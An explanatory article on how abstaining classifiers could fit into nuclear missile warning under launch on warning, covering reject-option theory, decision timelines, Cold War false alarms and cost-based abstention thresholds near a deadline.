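# Abstaining classifiers in missile warning under launch on warning

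## What is an abstaining classifier, and what is launch on warning?

An abstaining classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories but can leave an input unclassified when the evidence is too weak or unfamiliar. An ordinary classifier always assigns a category. In missile warning, the input is sensor data on a possible launch, and the categories are something like "attack" and "no attack". Launch on warning is the practice of launching a retaliatory nuclear strike based on sensor evidence, before the incoming missiles land.

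Abstention is useful because a person or another system can then examine the case, but that takes time, and launch on warning leaves very little. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing paper for Congress, gives analysts' estimate that a US president would have under ten minutes to decide. An abstention might slow the decision, speed it up, or only shift responsibility for it. No public experiment appears to have tested an abstaining classifier in a nuclear warning exercise, so much of the reasoning about its effects has to draw on other fields.

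### How a classifier abstains

In a hypothetical case, an infrared satellite detects a hot, bright point over a region that contains missile silos. The point moves, brightens for a minute and fades. A classifier receives the brightness, track and duration, and computes a score for each category, such as 0.58 for "attack" and 0.42 for "no attack". The scores add up to one. A plain classifier reports whichever category scores higher. Here it would report an attack, and the operator might never learn that the scores were close.

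The simplest way to build in abstention is a threshold. *Machine learning* is the general name for software that learns patterns from examples, and in that field the idea goes by "the reject option" or "selective prediction"; Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace it back to 1970. In the notation of *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), the program takes the largest score,

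r(x) = max π_i(x),

where x is the input and π_i(x) is the score for category i, and compares it with a threshold t. If r(x) falls below t, the program abstains. With t at 0.9, the invented detection scores 0.58 and gets no category. Raising t should leave fewer errors among the answers the classifier does give, provided its scores track how often it is right, but it also leaves more cases without an answer. Engineers plot that exchange as an error-reject curve. Where to set t when waiting itself has a cost is a harder problem.

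A score of 0.58 means that the detection looks partly like a missile and partly like something in another of the classifier's categories, such as sunlight on high cloud. Hendrickx and colleagues call abstaining in such a case ambiguity rejection. They distinguish it from novelty rejection, where the classifier abstains because the input is unlike its training data, the examples from which it learned. If the same point of light flickers in a way that matches none of those examples, perhaps because the missile is a new type or the sensor is failing, the classifier may still score "attack" at 0.97. This can happen because its scores must add up to one across its categories, none of which stands for "something else".

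A threshold on the largest score would let that case through. Catching it takes a second test, which measures how far the input lies from the training data. If the input fails that test, the program raises a novelty flag, which is one kind of uncertainty flag, the general term for any signal telling operators that the classifier has abstained or is unsure. The novelty test needs its own threshold, which engineers can tune only on stand-ins for things they have never recorded. A second sensor may well settle an ambiguous detection, but when the detection is novel, the operator has reason to disregard the 0.97 altogether.

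Deferral is abstention that also settles who acts next, by passing the case to a specified person, sensor or procedure, such as the duty officer or a ground radar that will have the object in view some minutes later. The theory of how to do this is called learning to defer. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) give each of several experts an expected error and a penalty for being consulted, and the program routes the case to the expert with the lowest total. In their extension, the program also chooses what extra information to obtain for that expert, at a further penalty, since a source that corrects one expert's mistakes may add nothing for another. In a warning centre, the penalty for consulting an expert would mostly reflect the time it takes.

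The recipient need not be human. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), which deals with ranking and triage systems, abstention often means falling back on an automated default system or simply withholding an action. Here, the fallback is whatever decides the case after an abstention, and the default is what happens if there is still no decision when time runs out. A designer can specify the fallback in detail without ever considering the default. In the invented case, the fallback might be the radar, and the default is whatever the command does if the radar has still shown nothing clear at the deadline.

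### Two errors, and why silos make one of them tempting

A warning system can raise a false alarm, reporting an attack when there is none, or miss an attack, either by reporting that there is none or by not reporting at all. If the classifier must always answer, reducing one kind of error with a given sensor usually increases the other. An abstaining classifier can reduce both by passing doubtful cases to a fallback, but the fallback also makes errors.

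Missile warning systems have produced false alarms, including one at the US warning centre NORAD on 9 November 1979. In September 1983 a Soviet system reported five American missiles. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) recounts that the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. The system had mistaken sunlight and cloud for launches. Under launch on warning, such an error could start a nuclear war, because nobody can call back a ballistic missile in flight.

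Governments have accepted that risk largely because of where they keep some of their missiles. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in a silo sits at a fixed point that an adversary can find and target. An accurate warhead will probably destroy the missile unless the missile has already been launched. According to the late Bruce Blair, a former launch officer whom the Congressional Research Service cites, US Minuteman missiles can fire about two minutes after the order reaches the war room, so launching them before the warheads arrive is physically possible. Submarines at sea are hard to find and bombers can take off and turn round, so a president who relies on them can wait. The pressure to launch quickly comes from the vulnerability of the silos and of the command system, which an attack might disable before anyone could send an order.

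Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019), a research group in Washington, show that the scientist Jerome Wiesner briefed President Eisenhower in June 1959 on infrared sensors that would let the United States launch after a warning. National Security Council staff of the same period doubted that US doctrine would allow the launch of "irrecallable" missiles on a warning system's information alone. A decade later Harold Brown, a future defence secretary, argued that launch on warning could deter an attack, because the Soviet Union would find it risky and unattractive to attack the Minuteman force if it thought the missiles might already have been launched.

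Sources define "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" differently. During the Cold War the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both as a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead. Blair distinguished the two, using "launch under attack" to mean that commanders would wait for confirmation of an attack but not for evidence of massive destruction. The National Security Archive, describing a 1958 State Department memo, applies "launch under attack" to a case in which bombs are already falling on British and American soil. The Joint Chiefs' definition is the relevant one for an abstaining classifier because it covers every launch based on sensor evidence before impact. "Launch under attack" is the official American term for this, but "launch on warning" is plainer.

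The alternative is to ride out an attack, waiting until warheads have exploded before deciding on retaliation. Soviet planners called this sort of strike *otvetnyy udar* and valued it because it gave leaders time to decide how to respond. Waiting also removes almost all the risk of retaliating over a false alarm, since sunlight on clouds can look like a launch to a sensor but causes no explosion. However, a country that waits would lose most of the missiles in its silos to a real attack.

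States that keep the option to launch early use procedures to try to prevent a launch on a false alarm. Under dual phenomenology, two kinds of sensor, normally infrared satellites and radar, must both show an attack. The commander then gives the leadership a confidence assessment, which states how sure the warning centre is that an attack is under way. The detection in the invented example came from one satellite, so it would not meet the two-sensor rule, whatever the classifier's output.

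### Which states keep the option

The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) says the country maintains the capability to launch during an ongoing nuclear attack but "does not depend on a launch-under-attack policy" to make its threat of retaliation believable. The guidance behind the report tells planners to keep reducing any pressure to launch in those conditions. It also keeps ICBMs on day-to-day alert, which makes the option available, and requires a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision. Informing that decision includes the warning process, so a classifier could still contribute there, but only with a person between it and the president.

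Russia's doctrine of November 2024 is more direct. The Russia Maritime Studies Institute's informal English translation, *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), gives the first condition that makes nuclear use possible as "the receipt of reliable information about the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. Another condition is reliable information about a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons that then cross the Russian border. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2024) read the latter as a launch-on-warning scenario. They also translate "reliable" as "verified", which suggests that somebody has checked the information against a second sensor, whereas "reliable" information might come from one good sensor. The doctrine does not define the term, so it is unclear whether a warning flagged as uncertain would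 qualify. The conditions permit nuclear use but do not require it, and the president decides.

China's policy is less certain because the main evidence comes from its rival, the United States. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) quotes the US assessment of December 2025 that China is pursuing an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which the Pentagon calls similar to launch on warning. Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes, and large ground radars can probably corroborate it, which would give China dual phenomenology like that of the United States and Russia. The Pentagon also believes that China has loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuelled missiles "very likely intended to support" the counterstrike, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly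 vulnerable Pentagon report* (2025). Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists monitors the silo fields with commercial satellite images and has not found enough evidence to corroborate the loading, though the Pentagon may have other intelligence.

Beijing has not confirmed any of this. China's State Council Information Office, in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), repeated the pledge never to use nuclear weapons first and wrote that China is improving its "strategic early warning" and "rapid response". Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, points out that this falls short of an admission. Liang also notes that China launched several ICBMs in quick succession in a December 2024 test, which the Pentagon takes as a sign that China could launch from many silos quickly. A counterstrike on a true warning may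 be compatible with the no-first-use pledge, but a launch on a false alarm would break it, because China would then be using nuclear weapons first.

### Machine learning in missile warning

There is little public evidence on this, and nearly all of it concerns the United States. The systems in service are semi-automated. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that detects and tracks possible launches while human operators interpret the results. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the US Space Force, has given operators new software for processing infrared satellite data as part of a programme called FORGE. According to its announcement, the software detects threats faster and improves accuracy. The announcement doesn't mention machine learning, so outsiders can't tell whether the software uses it.

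The closest thing to a fielded classifier is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, a filter from the defence company Northrop Grumman. It uses features such as an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether a track is likely to be a missile. Space Force staff follow thousands of potential missile incidents a month, according to C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, reports about 1,200 false alarms for each real launch on the Space-Based Infrared System, the main US warning satellites. If the 80% cut applied evenly, about 240 would remain. These are stray tracks at the sensor, far short of a false report of nuclear attack reaching a president. The 80% figure also covers only false alarms, which are one of the two possible errors. Discarding a track amounts to answering "no attack", and the figure doesn't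 show how many real launches the filter would discard. Northrop planned operational use for 2025. It is not publicly clear whether that happened, and in November 2026 Agahi still qualified the software's benefits with "if successful".

Stated plans go further. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, asked companies for software to fuse satellite, radar and intelligence data on space and missile threats. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, quotes the requirement for "confidence-scored alerts" that can go to an analyst, a human supervisor or a fully automated process, with results on screen within five seconds of the data arriving and preferably within two. A system that issues an alert with a confidence score of 0.58 has not abstained, and the reader still has to decide what the score means.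 Adding a score threshold and a named fallback would make it an abstaining system.

Admiral Richard Correll, who commands US nuclear forces as head of US Strategic Command, told a symposium in August 2026 that the Pentagon is modernising nuclear command and control and integrating AI, as Salem reported in *STRATCOM*. In GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Correll lists sensing among the uses and wants an integration that "preserves human judgment". He gives a general direction but no specification. Other announcements are less relevant than they first appear. The AI role that senior officers foresee in Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* is in missile defence, where a mistaken shot may waste an interceptor or, at worst, bring down a friendly aircraft. Space Systems Command also uses machine learning, but to evaluate sensor designs.

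The rest is speculation, some of it well grounded. Agahi suggests that AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, or pick out unusual sensor readings that point to a malfunction. The second proposal is close to a novelty flag. Both proposals are limited by a lack of data. Messmer, writing for the British institute Chatham House, notes that hardly any data from nuclear crises exist, and that a system trained on other data is more likely to miss or misread the signals in a crisis. A classifier for missile warning would have to learn from test flights, space launches, simulations and many false tracks, because no one has recorded a mass nuclear attack. A novelty flag that worked as intended might therefore appear for a real attack as well as for an odd reflection off a cloud, and the operator would see the same flag in both cases.

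## How many minutes are available, and where would an abstention fall in them?

An operator who sees the classifier abstain may have most of half an hour or almost no time, depending mainly on where the missile was launched. An ICBM fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, while a missile from a submarine off the coast may take 12 or fewer. Sensors, analysts and launch crews each use part of that time, and the president gets what remains.

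*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Navy lieutenant's master's thesis in operations research, gives a number for every step. The equipment it describes dates from the early 1980s, but ICBMs still take about as long to arrive, and the order of the steps seems to have changed little.

### From launch to the last moment for a reply

Within 30 seconds of a missile's launch, an infrared satellite detects the exhaust and a "quick look" report flags a possible launch. A fuller report with the launch point and direction follows a minute and a half later. Computers then need about 30 seconds to label the event a threat or no threat. The first automated classification therefore comes about 2.5 minutes after launch and relies on one kind of sensor.

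Duty officers immediately confer from four command posts: NORAD in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and ICBMs at the time; the Pentagon's command centre; and that centre's alternate in Maryland. They ask the ground station whether its screen shows the same thing. Inside NORAD's headquarters, one team compares the object with a catalogue of more than 4,000 objects already in orbit, while others look for solar activity or for intelligence about a planned test. Marsh allows about two minutes for the first conference, including the call to the ground station, if nobody disagrees.

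The second detection comes when the missile climbs into a radar's view, another three to seven minutes later. The delay is longest for a missile on a low, flat path. Radar confirmation arrives 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch. NORAD's commander takes about 30 seconds to state high or low confidence, and in Marsh's account "high" requires detection by both kinds of sensor. The president then joins the call.

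Marsh reserves the last three minutes for the retaliatory launch, in which staff encrypt the order and the missile crews decrypt it, check it and fire. She thought six minutes more realistic, to allow for "shock, confusion, dismay, denial" among crews who had only practised. The table below gives her figures, in minutes after the attacker's launch except in the last two rows.

| | ICBM | Submarine-launched missile |
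|---|---|---|
| Satellite report | 2 | 2 |
| Computer label | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Radar confirmation | 5.5 to 9.5 | 5.5 to 9.5 |
| Last moment to order a launch | 27 | 9 |
| Impact | 30 | 12 |
| Minutes left for the president | 20.5 to 17.5 | 2.5 to 0 |
| The same, if launching takes six minutes | 17.5 to 14.5 | none, unless officers rush the conferences |

(Marsh prints 13.5 where the table has 14.5. It looks like a slip, since taking three more minutes from 17.5 leaves 14.5.)

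The submarine column may be too pessimistic. Marsh reuses the ICBM's radar interval there, but elsewhere in the thesis she says the coastal radars detect a submarine's missile two to five minutes after launch. If they do, confirmation comes while the officers are still conferring, and the president would more often get about 2.5 minutes than none. But a submarine that fires from 500 miles away instead of 1,000, or on a flattened path, would remove those minutes.

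A president could also decide without the radar. In the ICBM case, that would leave 20.5 minutes no matter how late the radar was, but the president would have only a low-confidence assessment. Marsh doubted that any president would order retaliation on that basis, and she estimated that accidental war would be far more likely if one did.

### The three conferences

The calls between command posts follow a fixed order. Duty officers first hold a missile display conference to judge whether a detection is real. If NORAD's commander sees a possible threat, a threat assessment conference adds senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and precautions begin to protect aircraft and command posts. The president joins at the next stage, a missile attack conference. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, their 1980 report to the Armed Services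 Committee, Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote that nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. Marsh wrote the same in 1985.

NORAD gave Marsh the yearly counts. "Routine" display conferences dealt with events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, or with changes to the sensors.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
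|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over the seven years, officers conferred 999 times about a possible threat and went up a level six times. Marsh writes that in all six cases the sensor site had nothing on its own display. That can't be true of all six, because Hart and Goldwater list the four cases from 1979 and 1980, and in one of them a radar had tracked a real piece of a rocket, while in another the Soviet Union had fired real missiles in an exercise.

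Marsh attributes the near sixfold rise in possible threats to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so the rise is poor evidence that the sensors were getting worse. There are no newer public figures to extend the table, so Hayes (2026) reprints Marsh's counts in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. Hayes adds that staff at Buckley Space Force Base, which runs the warning satellites, see six to 20 missiles on a quiet shift, whereas the belligerents in recent wars have sometimes fired hundreds in a day.

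A missile display conference is already a kind of deferral from the machines to the duty officers. In 1983 these conferences happened about five times a week. An abstaining classifier might reduce that number by dismissing reflections and test launches with high confidence, or might equally increase it if an abstention became another reason to call a conference.

### Why later estimates are shorter

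Marsh's 20 minutes is longer than later estimates. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, a timeline for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, estimates that the president would have two to three minutes at best out of the same 30. The Congressional Research Service estimates under ten. Robert Gates, a White House staff member in the 1970s and later CIA director, recalled that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, had expected three to seven minutes. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes the passage.

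The sources agree on the flight time and differ mostly in how they define the president's time. Marsh counts from when the missile attack conference has assembled to the last moment when the crews could still fire. Everything the president has to do falls inside that interval. According to the Congressional Research Service, this includes hearing an assessment of the attack, hearing the options from the head of US Strategic Command, choosing a plan from the book that a military aide carries, and proving the president's identity with codes. The Service's own estimate covers absorbing the information, reviewing the options and deciding, after an allowance for mechanical and administrative steps. Lewis's estimate is narrower still, covering only the time left to weigh alternatives once officials have established that an attack is under way and considered whether it is a false alarm.

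Even with a slow radar and a six-minute launch, Marsh's model leaves 14.5 minutes. Only Lewis's three minutes would be left if reaching and briefing the president, authenticating the order and making further checks took more than 11 of those. That seems plausible if the president is asleep, but less so in a crisis when the advisers are already in the room. Assumptions about launch time matter less, since Blair puts it at about two minutes for the Minuteman force and *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) gives a minimum of five.

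All these estimates except Marsh's submarine case concern ICBMs. In a combined attack, submarine missiles could hit Washington and the command posts long before the ICBMs reached the silos. Marsh assumed that communications would keep working until impact. A president who doubted that would have to decide before the submarine missiles hit, even though the ICBMs were still 20 minutes from the silos.

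The newest evidence adds detail about procedure but does not change the estimates of available time. Hayes analyses a 2011 Strategic Command instruction, released in redacted form in 2018 and possibly superseded since. The instruction divides warning into detection, discrimination (deciding whether a launch is a threat) and notification. At each stage, according to the instruction, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but never eliminate them. Commanders in a region facing short-range missiles accept more false reports to get warnings faster. Warning to the president, by contrast, must be "unambiguous", a requirement that Hayes considers often misleading because real information is normally degraded. An abstention would explicitly mark a warning as not meeting that standard.

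### Three places for an abstention

The classifier could first abstain during sensor processing, about two and a half minutes after launch, when the computers would otherwise label the event. An operator could then look at the raw data, call the site or consult a second satellite that sees the same exhaust from another angle, all before the radar reports. Falcone and colleagues, in a fictional scene set in 2028, give the sensor operator under two minutes to evaluate and report a warning. For an ICBM, those two minutes add little delay because everybody is waiting for the radar anyway, provided the first conference starts without waiting for the operator's answer. In the submarine case, they are two minutes out of nine, and if the radar takes as long as Marsh feared, it reports after the deadline.

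In that scene the operator is meant to be the fallback, but new machine-learning tools have made the raw data inaccessible, so the operator can only accept or doubt the machine's conclusion. Deferring to a person who sees only the classifier's output delays the decision without adding evidence.

The classifier could next abstain at the confidence assessment, six to ten minutes after launch, if it still can't choose a category from the satellite and radar data. The judgment would then fall to the commander, who has advice from the senior officers in the threat assessment conference and a radar track that improves as the missile flies. For an ICBM, 17 to 21 minutes remain before the launch deadline, so on Marsh's figures the commander could watch the track for another five minutes and leave the president at least 12. On Lewis's figures, the same five minutes would take all the time the president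 has. Whether there is time to defer at this stage therefore depends on which estimate is more accurate, and the public evidence doesn't settle that.

With a submarine's missile, at most three minutes remain, and probably no new sensor data will arrive in that time. The officers could still wait to see whether the missile arrives. Marsh points out that if the system predicts impact in ten minutes and the officers are still arguing after 15, there was probably no launch. Waiting that long resolves the ambiguity very reliably, but it means giving up launch on warning for that attack and riding it out.

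An abstention at the leader's briefing comes too late for most fallbacks. The president can ask for an update, but both kinds of sensor have already reported. A flag at this point would give the president roughly the same information as a low-confidence assessment from NORAD. After a false alarm in October 1979, William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, described this problem to him in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), a memo named after the US nuclear war plan. The switchboard could have connected Brzezinski and the president instantly, Odom wrote, but they would have had "only the uncertain data" and no basis for a confident decision. If the president then gives no order, the missiles stay in their silos by default.

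### How long real ambiguities took

Odom got the call at four in the morning on 3 October. One of three radars on the West Coast indicated that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. NORAD kept repeating that it had "high confidence in the system" while Odom wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The duty officer at the Pentagon considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defence secretary, Harold Brown, but held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

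NORAD's phrase may have meant only that the radar was working properly, not that NORAD was confident a missile was coming. A classifier's confidence score can be misunderstood in the same way. Finding the cause also took much longer than dismissing the alarm. Two days later, *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (Odom, 1979) reported that a decaying Soviet space object now looked like a less probable explanation. A year after that, Hart and Goldwater attributed the alarm to a rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

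On 9 November 1979 a simulated mass attack appeared on NORAD's live displays. According to the National Security Archive, test software had got into the live system in a way that NORAD could never reproduce, and early press reports were wrong to say that a technician had loaded the wrong tape. The most direct account is Brown's report to Carter; Odom (1979) drafted its covering note in *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw anomalies within 60 seconds. The screen showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and showed none. A threat assessment conference judged the attack spurious in under six minutes. By then fighters had scrambled, ten of them according to the National Security Archive, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without the president. Brown insisted that no nuclear forces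 had gone on higher alert.

Later summaries differ. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes as the time between the appearance of the test data and NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. The two figures may start from different moments. A later National Security Archive headline also gives eight minutes, but reports that NORAD then concluded that an "attack was underway". Brown and the Air Force account both report the opposite, so the headline is probably missing a "no".

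Brown's version also needs some caution, because his department had made the error. Source notes in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy* record Carter's handwritten complaint that Brown should have told him immediately. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, could not work out from Brown's memo what had happened. The best-known story about that day may also be misdated. Gates wrote that Brzezinski, woken at three in the morning and told of 2,200 missiles, was a minute from calling Carter when the all-clear came. The Archive's 2012 account places this on 9 November, but the hour and the missile count fit the alert of 3 June 1980 at least as well.

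The alert of March 1980 was different because the missiles were real. Soviet forces fired them from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, and the predicted impact area for one track included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, wrote that the conference began at 21:32 Washington time on 14 March. It ended five minutes later, after officers established that both missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. SAC had already changed its readiness at 21:30, and the president's command aircraft began to roll as the conference opened. Hart and Goldwater date the event to 15 March and count four missiles, not two. Odom, writing the next day, may have counted only the tracks that came up on the call.

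In June a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment began putting stray 2s into messages that should have contained only zeros. On 3 June SAC's screen showed two missiles, then 200. Within two minutes crews were on their way to their bombers to start the engines. Brown's memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), explains that SAC took this precaution even when it knew the data were ambiguous. The sensors showed nothing, and the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning. Even so, the minute-by-minute record in Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a military talking paper, puts the start of the first conference 14 minutes after the false display, and it took 32 minutes to close the alert. The fault recurred on 6 June. NORAD dismissed the warning within about three minutes, but SAC's crews stayed on alert until 17 minutes after the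 first display.

Procedure contributed much to the delay on 3 June. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. The call automatically triggered the launch of the Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming. Brown's memo and the Senate report both explain the flight this way, though the National Security Archive calls the reasons for it mysterious.

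By Marsh's deadlines, the five minutes in March and six to eight in November would have been quick enough in an ICBM attack but would have left the president almost no time in a submarine attack. The 32 minutes on 3 June were longer than an ICBM's entire flight, although the officers had made up their minds much sooner.

In November and June, the errors arose downstream of the sensors, so a classifier reading raw satellite and radar data would have had nothing to classify or abstain on. One reading NORAD's processed messages might have raised a novelty flag when the count jumped from two to 200, but the officers noticed roughly the same thing themselves. March 1980 is a better case for abstention, because the launch was real and its destination was in doubt until a few more minutes of tracking settled it.

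Until June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber crews on any indication of attack, so a warning marked "uncertain" would have started the bombers' engines just as a confident one did. Budura records that SAC was then to wait until NORAD had stated its confidence or data had arrived directly from the satellites or coastal radars. Under that rule, an abstention that left NORAD unable to state its confidence would have kept the engines off until the direct data arrived.

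## When should a classifier abstain if waiting uses up the time to decide?

A classifier should abstain when even its best answer would do more harm, on average, than passing the case on. Passing it on does little harm early in an ICBM's flight but may do a great deal a few minutes before the launch deadline. Researchers have long had a rule for the case without a deadline, and a little algebra extends it to include one.

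### Chow's rule and unequal costs

C. K. Chow, an early researcher in pattern recognition, set out the basic rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let p be the probability, given the sensor data, that an attack is under way. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and an abstention costs c. Answering "attack" is wrong with probability 1 − p, so it costs 1 − p on average, and answering "no attack" costs p. Abstaining is the cheapest choice when c is below both. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the rule for two categories as

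c ≤ p ≤ 1 − c.

With c at 0.1, the classifier abstains when both its scores are between 0.1 and 0.9. Chow's rule sets the threshold t that the larger score must reach at 1 − c, which here is 0.9. If c is above 0.5, the classifier should never abstain, because the likelier of two answers is wrong at most half the time.

In missile warning the two errors have very different costs. Let M be the cost of a missed attack and F the cost of a false alarm. Answering "no attack" now costs pM on average, and answering "attack" costs (1 − p)F. The classifier should abstain when c is below both, which means when

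c/M < p < 1 − c/F.

If M = 1 and F = 10, a false alarm is ten times as bad as a missed attack. These numbers are only illustrative, and only their ratios matter, since doubling M, F and c together changes nothing. At c = 0.1 the classifier abstains when the probability of attack is between 0.1 and 0.99. At c = 0.5 it abstains between 0.5 and 0.95. The range closes when c reaches MF/(M + F), and the two limits meet at a probability of F/(M + F). Both are about 0.91 here. A classifier that had to answer every time would use that probability as its threshold.

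The abstention range shrinks mostly from the bottom. Between c = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the lower limit rises by 0.4 and the upper limit falls by only 0.04, so nearly all the detections that no longer qualify for abstention become "no attack". If p is 0.58 for the invented satellite detection, the classifier still abstains at c = 0.5 but answers "no attack" at c = 0.6. If the values of M and F are swapped, so that M = 10 and F = 1, the range shrinks mostly from the top. At c = 0.5 it then runs from 0.05 to 0.5, and the same detection becomes "attack". Which answer time pressure favours therefore depends on which error the designer considers worse.

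Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, tested a rule that abstains when a score falls between two limits, using the medical records of 768 women, some of whom had diabetes. Tortorella set the cost of abstaining, which represented having another system classify the case, at 12.5 and tried seven combinations of the other costs. The classifier should never have abstained in the four combinations where a missed case of diabetes cost 50, a false diagnosis cost 25, and a correct answer brought a benefit that abstaining gave up. Abstaining became worthwhile for some cases once the two errors cost 100 and 50. At 400 and 200, the classifier abstained on 70% of the diabetic women in the test set and 57% of the healthy ones, so a classifier following the best available rule can leave most cases to the fallback.

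### What an abstention costs near the deadline

Chow's rule treats c as a fixed price. In a warning centre, c depends on whether the fallback answers in time. Let q be the probability that it does, k the average cost when it does (mainly its own errors), and D the average cost of the default. Then

c = qk + (1 − q)D.

If the command treats an unresolved warning as no attack, D = pM, and if it treats one as an attack, D = (1 − p)F. These are the expected losses from answering "no attack" and "attack" respectively. As the fallback runs out of time, q falls towards zero and c approaches D. At the deadline, abstaining has the same outcome as giving the default answer.

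Before the deadline, the two defaults narrow the range from opposite ends. The table keeps M = 1 and F = 10 and sets k = 0.1.

| Chance that the fallback answers in time | Abstain if p is between (default: no attack) | Abstain if p is between (default: attack) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 and 0.99 | 0.10 and 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.10 and 0.98 | 0.55 and 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.10 and 0.95 | 0.84 and 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.10 and 0.92 | 0.90 and 0.99 |
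| 0% | same outcome as answering "no attack" | same outcome as answering "attack" |

An engineer has to know the default answer to set the thresholds, because the default applies when the fallback is late. When the default is no attack, the lower limit stays at 0.1, since a late fallback gives the same result as answering "no attack". This assumes that flagging itself adds no loss. If each flag adds a loss of 0.01 for the attention it takes, the lower limit rises to 0.2 by the time the fallback has only a 10% chance of arriving in time. When the default is attack, a late fallback risks the worse error, so the classifier should stop abstaining much sooner. For the detection at 0.58 with an even chance of a timely fallback, abstaining has an expected loss of 0.34 under the first default and 2.15 under the second, compared with 0.58 for answering "no attack".

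*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated inspection line in which parts reached a diverter 400 milliseconds after being photographed and passed by default if no decision had arrived. With no added delay, a learned program cost 0.84 more per part than a program with perfect rules. Steady delays of up to 380 milliseconds did not raise the perfect program's cost, but from 400 milliseconds on, every decision was late and both programs cost 7.52 per part. When the perfect program's delay varied by up to 50 milliseconds either way, it was late for 30% of parts at a nominal delay of 360 milliseconds. Marsh's submarine case has the same problem on a longer timescale, because the radar report may arrive before or after the launch deadline.

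The formula for c also assumes that slow answers are worth no more than quick ones, which may be wrong. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic language model, accept or reject 1,200 synthetic laboratory samples. If an answer was late, the software rejected the sample by default. With a 2.1-second deadline, 45% of the answers in the model's slower "thinking" mode arrived in time. These improved on the default by 0.05 on average, while the late ones would have improved on it by 0.25. Multiplying the on-time rate by the average value of an answer therefore predicted about twice the benefit that the thinking mode delivered.

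The harder samples may have taken longer and also gained most from thought, but the experiment couldn't separate the two. Duty officers may well show the same pattern. Because a classifier defers hard cases by design, estimating q from officers' response times on routine events would then give too high a value. Barazandeh and colleagues also rescored the answers, counting each late one as accepting the sample. The same calculation then understated the advantage of thinking at deadlines of four and six seconds, so even an estimate of the fallback's usefulness depends on the default for late answers.

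### Waiting for another reading

If the fallback is another sensor reading, the classifier can abstain and reconsider after taking it. Wald (1945) developed the standard method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. After each reading, the analyst updates the odds of attack, decides "attack" if they are above an upper limit or "no attack" if they are below a lower limit, and otherwise takes another reading. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer readings on average, but their proof doesn't account for a deadline.

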